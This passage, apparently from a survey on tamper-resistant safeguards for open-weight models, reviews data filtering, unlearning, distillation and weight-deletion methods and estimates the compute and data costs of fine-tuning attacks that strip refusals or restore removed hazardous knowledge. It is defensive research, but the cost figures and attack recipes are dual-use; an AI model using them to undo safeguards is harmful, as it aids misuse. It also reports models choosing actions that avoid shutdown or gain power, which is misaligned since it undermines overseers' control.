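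Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding more text, but this also removes harmless material and weakens the model's ordinary abilities. Very large models may also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they didn't test models large enough to rule this out.

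### Suppression during pretraining

A filtered model still picks up something about the forget domain from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to counter this by training the model against the forget domain while it was still learning everything else. They removed the most medical documents from the training text, up to 20% of its tokens, but kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for another use. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one suppression step on those documents:

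*θ* ← *θ* + *c* · η · ∇ℓ(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the weights, ℓ the loss on medical text, η the ordinary step size and *c* the strength of suppression. Normal training subtracts the gradient to make text easier to predict, but the suppression step adds it to make medical text harder to predict. The next 50 steps repair much of the damage to other subjects.

This is one of the oldest unlearning techniques, and it tends to harm a model's general ability when developers apply it after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi found that it worked better during pretraining than six more elaborate alternatives. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other medical papers. The RMU models also used document filtering, so that column measures what RMU adds to filtering.

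| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack needed about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone. This advantage grew with each increase in size, while RMU added little at any size. Suppression barely changed the models' loss on general text, but it made them worse at biology.

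All of these numbers are small in absolute terms. Every model reached the unfiltered model's loss, and the largest document-filtered one did so after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This seems to be a serious problem for the counting argument, because so few tokens of medical papers can't contain all the medicine the unfiltered model learned from billions of tokens.

The use of loss as the measure probably explains this. Loss is averaged over every token in a medical paper, including ordinary words and the standard phrases of journal writing. The attacked model is fine-tuned on such papers, but the unfiltered model it is compared with is not. The attacked model can therefore close the gap in loss partly by learning how the papers are written, while still lacking many of the facts. Testing both models on held-out facts after the same fine-tuning would distinguish recovered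 knowledge from learned style.

Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions offer a partial check. They continued the attack on their two largest models well past the point where the loss had recovered. At the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, so the extra protection wasn't limited to the style of the papers. But by then the token-filtered models were doing as badly as the suppressed ones, so suppression looks less exceptional here than it does in the table.

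One of their comparisons shows that a test before the attack can be misleading. A training program uses running averages of recent gradients to calculate how to change the weights. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model's medical loss before the attack was far higher than when each had its own, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Suppression with separate averages looked weaker at first but lasted at least as long.

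Glarou and Jaggi don't yet know why suppression slows relearning. The model may contain less medical knowledge, or its weights may be arranged so that medical knowledge is harder to add. They did one pretraining run per setting, and their models were much smaller than those people usually download, so the twentyfold gain needs testing at larger sizes.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

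A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered text can still try to get a model without the knowledge. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. For each position in a text, training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities,

Σ *p*_T(*v*) · log( *p*_T(*v*) / *p*_S(*v*) )

where *p*_T(*v*) and *p*_S(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that it can also leave unwanted knowledge behind.

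Their first experiment tested whether a model's behavior reveals what is in its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. For comparison, they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions.

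All three models now handled Korean equally badly. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the one that had never seen Korean. They got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

This is stronger evidence than most failures of unlearning because the method had achieved its goal of making the bilingual model's outputs match those of a model that had never learned Korean. Korean was still easy to recover from the bilingual model's weights. Even a better unlearning method could therefore fail in the same way if its success were judged only by the model's outputs. For the knowledge to be hard to restore, the model has to start from weights that don't contain it.

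In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfect English-only teacher to copy. Lee and colleagues used three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, to make a teacher that did badly in the forget domain, and then distilled it into a new model. The teacher still had the knowledge, but its predictions showed little of it, so the student had little to learn from. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

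The quality of the teacher affected how durable the student was, because distillation can't remove knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of the forget-domain problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher, and it had lost more of its ability to add and subtract. Its student was the least durable of the three.

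Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

*θ*_start = (1 − α) · *θ*_unlearned + α · β · *N*

*N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distilling the unlearned model into it. More damage made relearning slower but required more repair. In the language and arithmetic tests, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing power.

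Results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the version that needs less compute to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. It slowed relearning, but the model lost nearly 5 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and ability. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair would protect a model of this kind as well as it protected the small ones.

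### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

The last route lets the model learn the hazardous material but controls which weights store it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique. Normally, each training example can change any weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes based on the example's topic, so that text from the forget domain mainly affects a chosen set of weights, which the developer later deletes.

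Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, which they call SGTM. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text that a classifier labels as forget-domain changes only the weights set aside for it.
- Some of the text that clearly belongs to the retain domain trains the model with those weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
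- All other text, including anything the classifier is unsure about, changes the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This method has an advantage over filtering when some documents are mislabeled. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With SGTM, the reserved weights already specialize in the subject, so a missed document changes mainly those weights, and setting them to zero removes most of what the model learned from it.

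To measure how much knowledge survives deletion, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the domain to forget. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

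They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They attacked each version by fine-tuning it on biology articles mixed with other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model without a safeguard. The version unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. The version trained with SGTM also needed 92 million, although its training data included all of those articles. These counts aren't comparable with Glarou and Jaggi's, because the models, texts and targets differ.

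The protection slowed the model's learning of general subjects by about 5% or 6%. Shilov and colleagues found that part of the resistance arose because a slightly weaker model is slower to learn anything. Late in the attack, SGTM behaved much like an equally weak model trained without biology articles. It is therefore safer to conclude that SGTM roughly matched filtering than that it did better.

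Roland and colleagues put the hazardous knowledge in separate modules, small additions to each layer of the model. The output of a layer is

*h*_out = Σ *m*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

where *E*₁ is the shared part, which is always on, and each other *E*ᵢ is a module for one subject. Setting *m*ᵢ to 0 removes that module. Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. With one training run, they could produce versions with different combinations of these abilities, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

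Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject from the training text. It also held up about as well against fine-tuning on 0.5 million tokens from the missing subject, which mostly reversed an ordinary unlearning method. When only half of the training text was labeled, the filtered model learned as much about the supposedly missing subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with modules. Both figures are well above zero, partly because related text also teaches a good deal about those subjects.

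The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on a module's subject also changed the shared weights, because blocking them all would have reduced the model's ability too much. The shared weights may therefore keep some hazardous knowledge that an attack with 0.5 million tokens was too small to reveal. A longer attack, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, would better test whether removing a module is as good as never training on the subject.

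A developer who publishes such a model has to delete the modules from the file, since anyone who receives a switched-off module can switch it on again. The developer could keep the complete version for vetted researchers. Roland and colleagues haven't tested what happens when a company then trains the model to follow instructions, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. Like Shilov and colleagues, they judged success by loss on text, so neither study shows directly whether a model with deleted weights could answer the questions that matter.

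## What it costs to undo each safeguard, and whether the cost deters anyone

Someone who has a model's weights and suitable data can keep training the model until it does what they want. Some researchers conclude that neither refusal training nor knowledge removal can last against such a person. If they are right, the two safeguards differ mainly in what they cost to undo, and a developer needs to know whether that cost would deter anyone.

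Roger, who designed the test on held-out facts with Deeb, expects fine-tuning to favor the attacker far more than jailbreaking does. Finding a good jailbreak for a well-defended model is tedious, but with fine-tuning the attacker gains a lot from a little effort, and defenders find individual attacks much harder to patch. He considers lasting resistance hopeless against someone with full access and decent resources.

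Successful resistance to fine-tuning would also make Deeb and Roger's test less reliable, because the test uses fine-tuning to reveal hidden facts. If a developer could make a model that resisted fine-tuning, the model might still have knowledge that only a password would unlock, and the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone.

Roger's argument is a forecast, based on how easily past defenses have broken. For one large class of defenses, there is also a proof.

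### Slowing the attacker down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* studies defenses that try to make fine-tuning slow. Training moves the weights in steps, and the more sharply the loss curves, the smaller those steps have to be. In the simplest setting, the best standard method needs about

*k* ≈ √(2 · *L* · *d*² / ε)

steps, where *L* is the sharpest curvature, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the weights the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A defender can't do much about *d*, because a pretrained model is already close to the weights for most tasks. That leaves *L*. Making the curvature 10,000 times as sharp means 100 times as many steps.

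The paper's defense, SpecDef, rewrites a few layers in a way that keeps the model's answers the same but greatly increases the curvature of the loss. Training steps of ordinary size then damage the model badly, and it learns almost nothing from steps small enough to avoid the damage. At high enough strength, SpecDef stopped ordinary fine-tuning on models of up to 20 billion parameters and barely changed their benchmark scores. It also stops harmless fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback for an open-weight model.

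The paper then proves that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by making the model larger. If the defender multiplies the key quantity in the weights by α, an attacker who makes the model *k* times as large can reduce the multiplier to

α^(1/*k*)

If α is one million, an attacker who triples the model's size reduces the multiplier to 100. If the defender then raises α a millionfold, to one trillion, the attacker can get back to 100 by doubling the enlarged model, to six times the original size.

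In a test on a small model with every layer protected, the attacker had to make the model about four times as large to undo a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times as large to undo one of 10 million. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The paper concludes that these defenses are useful against accidents and can deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a state that wanted to build weapons.

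The proof doesn't cover data filtering. A filtered model can train at normal speed, but the attacker has to supply the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtering could still be hard to undo even if every attempt to slow training fails.

### Similar attacks on both safeguards

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) put unlearned and refusal-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through similar attacks. For unlearning, they applied eight methods to biology knowledge and saved eight versions of the model for each method. For refusal, they took nine published models, eight with refusal training and one trained to comply with any request. They used eleven attacks, five through prompts and six through changes to weights or activations.

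The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for six of the unlearning methods. ELM trains a model to write as if it didn't know the subject. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of long answers on ordinary topics before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
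| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The two methods left out of the table both ended at 64%. Prompts raised no unlearned model above 39%, so a developer who had tested only with prompts would have thought most of these methods successful. Tampering was also cheaper. The fine-tuning attacks needed between 1 and 16 passes through the model in each direction, while one of the automated prompt searches needed up to 25,600 forward passes. (The passes covered different amounts of text, so this is only a rough comparison.)

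Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, although their appendix lists a few runs of 25 or 50 steps. A single fine-tuning step on 64 excerpts from general biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

TAR was the exception, as the best attack recovered only 8 of the 42 points that TAR had removed. But TAR had also ruined the model's ordinary writing, and Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable" for that reason. The resistance also failed with different training data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that after about 66 steps of training on some of the test's questions, a TAR model scored above 60% on the rest.

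The fine-tuning attacks also made every refusal-trained model more compliant, using 16 to 64 examples and 2 to 16 steps. These results, measured with StrongREJECT, don't show which safeguard lost more. A rise of 0.4 in StrongREJECT can't be compared directly with a rise of 40 points on WMDP-Bio, because the first means fuller compliance and the second means more correct answers to biology questions.

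The budgets are easier to compare. Both kinds of safeguard failed against a few dozen examples and a handful of steps on the same base model. To compare the damage as well, one could express each result as a share of what the safeguard had changed:

share undone = (score after attack − score before attack) / (score without safeguard − score before attack)

The share is (66 − 26) / (70 − 26), or 91%, for circuit breaking, 70% for RMU and 19% for TAR. A similar calculation for refusal would need the StrongREJECT score of a model without refusals, which the ninth model, trained to comply with everything, could provide. But equal shares would mean only that each attack had gone equally far toward its own goal.

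### What recovery cost in protein models

None of the models that Che and colleagues attacked had been pretrained on filtered data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to undo a filter, but in models trained on proteins rather than English. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and in the process picks up patterns that help predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral proteins out of the training data.

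The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the training sequences. Before any tampering, the filter worked. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences and measured how much computation each one needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each). To predict hidden letters as well as the unfiltered model, the 150-million-parameter model needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs, the 650-million-parameter model 4.1 to 4.6, and the largest model 14 to 24. For the largest model, that is 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

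The recovery seems to have been more than superficial, because the recovered and unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations almost equally well after further training on the same laboratory measurements. The attack slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved those for viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost, which rose with model size, could become a real obstacle for much larger models. How much larger depends on how fast the cost grows. Restoring a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost at most about $7,900 if the cost rose in proportion to size, or $790,000 if it rose with the square of size. It's unclear from their measurements which is closer, because the researchers trained each model only once and checked the largest at only four points during fine-tuning.

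Pretraining used about 315 billion tokens per model, and the whole fine-tuning run used 1.31 billion, or 0.42% as many. An attacker might therefore be able to undo the effect of data filtering on a large model for less than half a percent of what the developer paid to train it.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the price of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered language models. One full run would have taken about 10 hours on an H200, a newer chip, and cost about $50 at $5 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has the data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Their estimate is more reliable for running the attack than for fully recovering the filtered knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted an attack of this size.

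### One unit for every attack

A standard rule makes it possible to compare attacks on models of different sizes:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so it took

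6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. At that speed it does about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour, which works out to $3.30 per exaFLOP. The 12.6 exaFLOPs would therefore cost about $42, close to the $50 they got by counting hours.

An illustrative attack on refusal would train a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 examples of 512 tokens each, going through them twice. Processing those 65,536 tokens would take about 0.003 exaFLOPs, which an H100 would finish in about nine seconds for one cent. This matches the size of the largest refusal attacks that Che and colleagues ran, if all their examples were as long as they allowed. Many successful attacks in earlier work used fewer examples.

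The table applies the same rule and prices to other attacks. The two medical rows come from the experiments in which Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining.

| Attack | Parameters | Tokens | ExaFLOPs | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, illustrative | 8 billion | 65,536 | 0.003 | 1 cent |
| Unlearned biology, one step | 8 billion | up to 32,768 | up to 0.0016 | half a cent |
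| Filtered medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | a fifth of a cent |
| Filtered medicine with suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 4 cents |
| Filtered biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 12.6 | $42 |
| Filtered viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

These prices are for one successful run, but attackers usually have to try several configurations. Forty runs would cost 40 cents for the refusal attack and about $1,700 for the attack on filtered biology. Neither figure includes the attacker's time, which would probably cost more than the computing in most of these cases.

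The table doesn't show that a filter can take less compute to undo than refusal training, because the filtered medical model is about an eighth the size of the model in the refusal example and the attackers had different goals. Among the filtered models alone, the compute needed ranges from 0.0006 to 24 exaFLOPs, a factor of about 40,000.

### Why the figures for filtered models differ so much

Model size explains some of the range. A larger model takes more compute per token and usually has more specialized knowledge to recover. Dividing the tokens used in the attack by those used in pretraining removes part of this effect. The resulting ratio is at most 0.42% for the largest protein model, 0.055% for the biology attack and 0.01% for the suppressed medical model. The highest and lowest still differ by a factor of about 40, so size can't explain the whole range.

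Estimates of how hard it is to restore removed knowledge also depend on how recovery is defined. Glarou and Jaggi treated the knowledge as recovered when a model's loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, which the model can partly achieve by learning the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to biology questions, where learning style helps much less.

However, restoring a model's loss can take more compute than restoring its performance on a practical task. In the largest protein model, matching the unfiltered model at predicting hidden letters took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, but matching it at predicting the effects of mutations took only 4.8 to 7.1. An attacker who cares about one practical task may not need to restore everything the filter removed. The relevant figure for a defender is the least compute needed for a recovery that would be useful to someone, and average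 loss may be a poor guide to it.

The attacker's data can make an even larger difference. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but trained it on WMDP-Bio's own multiple-choice questions instead of scientific papers. The attack used 1,020 questions, and the other 255 were kept for scoring. The model's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 41% to 62% in about 126 training steps, which covered roughly 750 questions.

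If each question is about 150 tokens long, that attack took 0.005 exaFLOPs, about 1/2,700 of the compute in the attack with papers. Taken at face value, the result would mean someone could reverse the filter for two cents.

But the attack probably didn't restore 21 points' worth of missing biology knowledge. The attacked model outscored the unfiltered version, which got only a little above 50% on the full test, so part of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the filter. Questions written for the same test share topics, and their correct answers tend to be longer than the wrong ones. Training on 750 of these questions could teach a model to exploit such patterns. The score on the robust subset, or on the version without answer options, would have been more informative.

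The same experiment is more useful for comparing safeguards. Under the same training setting, unlearned models needed between 20 and 66 steps to pass 60%. The filtered model needed 126, about two to six times as many, even with data that favored the attacker. The comparison isn't exact. The filtered model started closer to 60%, but it also came from a weaker base model, which may explain some of the difference.

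### Whether data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is "not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps would cost very little. They reply that an attacker may run out of good data before computing power.

The attack data came from WMDP, a benchmark whose datasets and tests cost Li and colleagues over $200,000. If an attacker had to spend that much, the data would cost almost 5,000 times as much as the $42 of computing, and the price of chips would hardly affect the total.

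That figure overstates the cost in some ways, because it includes expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and covers cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $20,000, the data would cost more than 400 times as much as the computing.

In another way, the figure is too low. WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous information, and someone who wanted a model to help with a real weapon would need documents that contain it. Those are harder to find, and picking out the reliable ones takes expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to how well a model learns from it, so a small, careful collection might work as well as a large one.

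The argument clearly fails for the protein experiments. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues think it reasonable to exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate. They caution that this exclusion may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. For proteins, they suggest controlling access to the models or to the data, and one of their findings makes controlling the data look more promising. When they removed only some viral families from pretraining, performance fell mostly on those families. The models needed data on a family to become good at it and could not easily generalize from other families.

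They also found that training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, improved its predictions for viral ones. This closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model as it was before the same training. That training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Restricting access to the missing data would therefore preserve only part of the filter's effect.

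Only the first attacker has to pay the full cost of the data. A dataset that took $20,000 to compile can be copied for free, and one restored model can serve everyone who downloads it. The cost would be $20 per person if 1,000 people used the model. It therefore deters attackers most while the data is scarce and private, and a single leak could remove it.

A few examples of compliance can undo refusal training, and harmless text from the right field can undo most unlearning, so scarce data does little to protect either safeguard. Only someone attacking a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge. This difference probably matters more than the difference in computing power required.

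### Which safeguard costs most to undo

Filtering ranks as the safeguard that takes the most effort to undo, and this is the best-supported part of the ranking. Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues each attacked filtered and unlearned models in the same way, and all found that filtering took more effort to undo than unlearning. The size of the gap differed between studies, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments alone it ranged from 1.5 times for document filtering to 13 times for removing individual words.

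These comparisons are better evidence than the exaFLOP table because each holds the model, data and measure roughly constant. They support fairly high confidence that a good filter is harder to reverse than today's unlearning methods, at least by fine-tuning, but much less confidence in any particular ratio. The largest of these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown how the ratio would change in a model large enough to be a serious source of expert help.

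The ranking of refusal training below unlearning is much less certain. Che and colleagues broke both with similar amounts of compute. In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, ten samples undid more of RMU than of refusal training, but less of NPO. The two are too close to rank on compute alone. Refusal training ranks last mainly because an attacker can undo it without data from the hazardous field, which justifies only moderate confidence. A weak unlearning method could well be easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training.

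Computing costs alone would deter almost nobody who wanted to undo any of these safeguards. Even $1,700 for forty long runs is within reach of a small company, a criminal group or a determined individual. The need for skill and data deters more people. It would stop someone who can download a model but can't fine-tune one. It might also stop someone who can fine-tune one but can't tell a sound virology protocol from a bad one, though not a state program, which has people who can do both.

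Even people who lack the skill to remove a model's refusals can now download thousands of models with the refusals already removed. If one capable group restored the missing knowledge to a filtered model and published the weights, everyone else would likewise only need to download them. The cost of restoring the knowledge therefore has to deter the first group willing to restore and publish such a model.

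## What each safeguard cannot do without the other

Someone who wants one answer from a filtered model can put a document containing it in the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool that finds such a document, without teaching the model a whole subject. The counting argument for filtering was based on an attacker who wanted the model to know the opening years of all 1,000 railway stations, but a user with a question about one station needs only one line of a timetable.

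### Supplying the knowledge at the time of use

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget domain. They gave their models the questions both closed-book, without the abstract, and open-book, with it.

The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering a subject out of the training data didn't stop a model from using a text about it. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking, however, were less likely to give the right answer even when the abstract contained it, probably because circuit breaking disrupts activations on forget-domain text whether that text comes from the user or from the model.

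No defense withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. The fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied what the filter had left out.

Each layer had its own weakness, so an attacker's total effort is the sum of the effort needed to defeat each layer, not the product. A second layer can still reduce the number of people who get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of would-be attackers can fine-tune a model and 10% can find the right documents. If the two skills are independent, only 1% can do both. But if someone publishes a copy of the model without the circuit breaking, anyone with the documents can use it, and the share rises back to 10%.

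Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models also made them more resistant to weaker attacks, namely prompts containing solved example questions and direct changes to the models' activations.

### Whether the passage makes the model unnecessary

O'Brien and colleagues remark that a model probably adds little when a search tool can find the dangerous information, because a person could use the same tool without the model. What matters is the model's uplift:

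uplift = P(success with passage and model) − P(success with passage alone)

If the answer is a phrase in the abstract, a careful reader will find it, so a model provides almost no uplift. The remark is less convincing for tasks that take work after the reading. A boiler manual may contain everything needed for a repair, yet a homeowner may not be able to tell which of its 300 pages explains a strange noise. If homeowners succeed 20% of the time with the manual alone and 70% with a model that can read it, the uplift is 50 percentage points, even if the model's training data never mentioned boilers.

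It is unclear which kind of task the open-book test represents. O'Brien and colleagues describe its questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they instructed the model that wrote the questions to make them require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. Because every answer was in the abstract and the models only had to pick a letter, lookup could explain much of their success. The test therefore provides little evidence about planning or troubleshooting.

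The nearest evidence on reasoning comes from Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which wrote nonsense about health. They could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly, so general language ability evidently didn't make up for the missing background knowledge. However, these models had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them no passage to work from.

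Larger models are likely to make better use of unfamiliar text. Rathi and Radford themselves say that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples from a search tool. If so, the remark about search tools will become less true as models improve, because a model that reasons better adds more to the same passage.

They also point out that such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. That helps a company that hosts its own model, but people who have their own copy can run it without the monitor. Filtered models can use text supplied to them, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosting company could connect one to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only.

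### Harms that need no rare knowledge

Writing a harassing message or a fraudulent email takes only ordinary words and a basic grasp of how people react. A developer can't filter that knowledge out of the training data, but could filter out examples of harassment and fraud. Two studies from 2025 suggest that filtering out such examples can backfire.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave every model safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless math problems, and measured how often attempts to get harmful replies succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on unselected text and 43.8% for the one pretrained only on text rated 0.

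Adding material worked better than removing it. The rate fell to 33.6% when they restored the text rated 1 to 3, rewritten to explain why it was sensitive. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. They concluded that "safety is not about censorship". The strict filter had also removed much merely sensitive text, including some history, so the five-point rise doesn't isolate the effect of removing harmful examples.

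In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. With 10% toxic text, the model's average toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100, but its toxicity became easier to reduce. Weak steering, which shifts a model's activations while it writes, lowered the score to 16.3 for this model and only to 36.3 for the model trained on clean text. Preference training lowered the scores to 27.5 and 38.9, respectively.

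Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 in the model's activations, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Suppose the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the slang direction, which damages harmless writing. With an overlap of 0.2, they move only 2 units along the slang direction. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that a feature became less entangled as the model saw more examples of it.

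This approach suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. The evidence that toxic training data also helps against jailbreaks is weak. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained on toxic text and 46% for the one trained on clean text, a gap that could be due to chance.

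### Facts and dispositions

These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering works for precise facts but not for dispositions, which would reconcile them with the success of filtering in biology. A model may need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it, but it doesn't need to know virology to respond safely to questions about it.

They tested part of this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one not. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average than the unfiltered one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on both models.

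This supports the hypothesis, but the comparison with biology is loose because the biology models were four times as large and the researchers scored them on knowledge rather than compliance. A cleaner experiment would filter both kinds of text from the same pretraining data, then attack the resulting models equally hard.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that filtering did change one disposition. They asked 6.9-billion-parameter models to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model pretrained without most text about AI.

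So the hypothesis is too strong if it means that filtering can never affect a disposition. The difference is likely because a model learns how AI systems supposedly behave from a recognizable set of stories and articles, which a developer can filter out. But it can learn to comply with requests from almost any helpful exchange, and a developer can't filter those out.

Adding examples again helped more than removing them. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9% without any filtering. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The benefit persisted through later training and harmless fine-tuning. However, it didn't stop models trained on narrowly unsafe data from misbehaving more generally, so it offers little assurance against deliberate tampering.

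### Erasing toxicity from a trained model

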